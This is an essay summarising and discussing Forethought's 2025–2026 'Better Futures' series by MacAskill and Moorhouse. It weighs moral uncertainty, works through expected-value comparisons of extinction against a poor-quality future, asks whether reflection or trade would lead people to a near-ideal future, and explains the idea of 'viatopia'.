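Uncertainty about which theory of value is right doesn't clearly favour the fussy ones. Suppose someone is equally confident in three views, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this assumes the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged in this way would have had to cut the weight they gave to the view on which value has no upper limit to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

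But the alternatives conflict. The two authors compare a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, to a risky one, with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Depending on how they weigh the theories, the cautious plan is much better, slightly better or much worse. Astronomers could help by finding out whether we have neighbours and how much of the universe we can reach, but we can't learn how to compare the theories by observation.

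### Is a poor future a bigger problem than extinction?

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the expected value of the future if we survive. "Surviving" here means avoiding any catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, including a takeover by AIs whose existence has no value. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that the chance of survival is 80% and that survivors would achieve 10% of the attainable value. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the attainable value.

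Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and survivors can expect to achieve 10% of the value of a best feasible future. If a best feasible future is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02, while guaranteeing that survivors achieve a best feasible future would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. On these numbers, poor quality loses 36 times as much expected value as the risk of extinction. Raising the expected quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating that risk.

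The result depends heavily on both the chance of survival and the fraction of attainable value that survivors would achieve. If those are 99% and 1%, poor quality is 9,801 times as big a problem as extinction. With an 80% chance of survival, and survivors who could expect 53% of the attainable value, like the common-sense utopia in the averaging example, it is only about 3.5 times as big. If the chance of survival is 5% and survivors would achieve 10% of the attainable value, extinction is about twice as big a problem as poor quality. In general, poor quality is the bigger problem whenever the chance of survival is higher than the fraction of value that survivors would achieve.

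*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's opening post in the series, cites several estimates of existential risk. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of extinction at about 4%, a group of forecasters with strong records put it at 1%, and Toby Ord put the total existential risk this century at 16%. One commenter replies that the people who have studied AI's dangers longest tend to be much more pessimistic. Another objects that pessimists are more likely to enter the field and stay in it. Studies that tracked researchers' estimates from before they entered the field could help settle this.

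A large problem may still be one that people can do little about. On MacAskill's numbers, cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% would be worth as much as raising the quality of the future from 10% to 10.125%. But we have some idea how to prevent a pandemic, and much less how to improve the values of people living a million years from now. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance. It would help to know whether any past attempt to shape a society's values had intended effects that lasted for centuries.

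Some readers think improving the future is also a safer aim than ensuring survival, because survival could be bad if it led to vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Others reply that hardly any policy is sure to improve the future. Giving digital minds rights might protect them but leave humans powerless. A single world power might make survival more likely while removing the competition that has driven much of human progress.

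### Would reflection lead people to the target?

A rare outcome can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would aim for a mostly-great future in the same way. MacAskill used to think that, if we survive, the future would achieve less than 1% of its attainable value on average. Partly because of the essay's arguments, he now says 5–10%.

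The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone would eventually discover what is good and want to promote it. Even a dictator might then bring about a eutopia. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this, and the view has some support. People already agree that health and freedom are good, and many apparently moral disputes, such as those about legalizing euthanasia, are partly about facts. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes. And once people had everything they wanted for themselves, even a weak desire to do good might be enough to make them spend the rest of their wealth on it.

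Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find this convincing. Health is useful for almost any goal, so people can agree about it while disagreeing about what ultimately matters. They may stop agreeing once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

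Past agreement may also have come more from pressure than from reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Movements against discrimination succeeded partly because the victims could protest and strike. Chickens can't protest or strike, and engineers might design digital servants that never want to.

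The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They donate about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Some may be planning to give more later, but the figure gives little reason to think that rich people run out of other uses for their money. Some people might keep wanting more galaxies however many they had, as collectors do with stamps.

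Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people wouldn't want to learn or act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

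The second half of the dilemma depends on the target being narrow, since rough agreement would be enough to satisfy an easygoing view. If the target is narrow, reaching it takes a precise view about which minds and experiences to create, and our shared human nature is too vague to lead all of us to the same one. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. They think it more likely that almost nobody would converge, or that many kinds of mind would, perhaps because the arguments for the right view are much stronger. In either case, keeping power in human hands would not be enough to secure a eutopia.

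Researchers could look for signs of convergence now by giving people from different cultures the same facts, plenty of time and a variety of advisers, and seeing whether their views moved closer together. The most informative questions would be in areas like population ethics, where people have little practical reason to agree.

### Could a minority get there by trade?

The two authors think a mostly-great future is more likely to come from bargaining. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group of totalists wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the totalists have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also combine their aims, so if some value bliss and others wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

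This could help settle the dispute over posthumans. In a 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future keeps recognizably human values, with the view that great futures must be radically different from the present. People who held the first view could keep the Earth, and those who held the second could settle distant stars. If the posthumans kept to this deal, they would give up almost nothing. But it would satisfy only humans who cared mainly about their own part of the universe, not those who found a galaxy of swarm minds horrifying wherever it was.

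Trade works badly between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If two religions each want every galaxy used for worshipping their own god, neither has much to offer the other. The problem could get worse as people become richer, because they will already have satisfied the wishes that take few resources.

Threats are even more dangerous. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless animal lovers handed over their wealth. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Trade also can't help if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans what a minority cares about most. Evidence that societies can enforce agreements between groups of very unequal power and reliably punish extortion would therefore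 be encouraging.

Perhaps nobody would need to aim at the good. Humanity became much richer although few people were trying to enrich the whole world, because trade usually benefits both sides. But self-interest gives people no reason to create happy strangers, and it may motivate them to create miserable servants.

### Is a small fraction of the best good enough?

Moorhouse sees a "missing mood" in his own way of describing the future. A common-sense utopia might have only a hundred-thousandth of the attainable value. Describing it that way makes it sound barren, but its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and it would be far better than anything humanity has achieved so far.

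This is a good reason not to despair of such a world, but it doesn't refute the calculation. If we could choose between a common-sense utopia and something 100,000 times better, the difference would matter a great deal, however wonderful the utopia was. Whether the utopia counts as "very good" depends on what we compare it with, and no evidence could show that the present is the wrong baseline.

There is also a practical objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to an expedition sailing to a small, distant island. A commenter in the same thread agrees that the island is small, but prefers to think of society as a ship already passing through better and worse waters. If we'll probably miss the island whatever we do, we might do better to improve the ship and head for the nearest good waters. The commenter cites the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of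 the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

Suppose steady reform would certainly give us a future worth 0.08. An attempt to reach the ideal has a 10% chance of a future worth 0.9, but otherwise gives us one worth 0.01. The attempt has an expected value of 0.099, so it is slightly better on average, although it will probably fail. If its chance of success is only 5%, its expected value falls to about 0.055, and reform is better. Nobody knows the real chance even roughly, which favours reform unless people can pursue the ideal without giving up much.

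Moorhouse replies that he isn't recommending a desperate gamble. He agrees that doing whatever makes a great future most likely could be harmful, for example if it meant giving one group all the power and hoping it chose well. He also says that the plan with the highest expected value isn't always the right one. He hopes that both approaches lead to similar policies in practice, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much power. MacAskill aims for something less specific than a eutopia. He calls it "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make big decisions thoughtfully and keep their options open. Ord's long reflection would be one version of viatopia.

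A viatopia looks like a good state for society to be in as well as a step towards an ideal one, so the disagreement may be smaller than it seems. It matters most when reaching a good state conflicts with pursuing the ideal, and history has examples on both sides. Some utopian movements of the twentieth century did enormous harm in pursuit of societies they never achieved. But abolitionists also held out for a distant ideal, while others proposed only that owners should treat their slaves more kindly.
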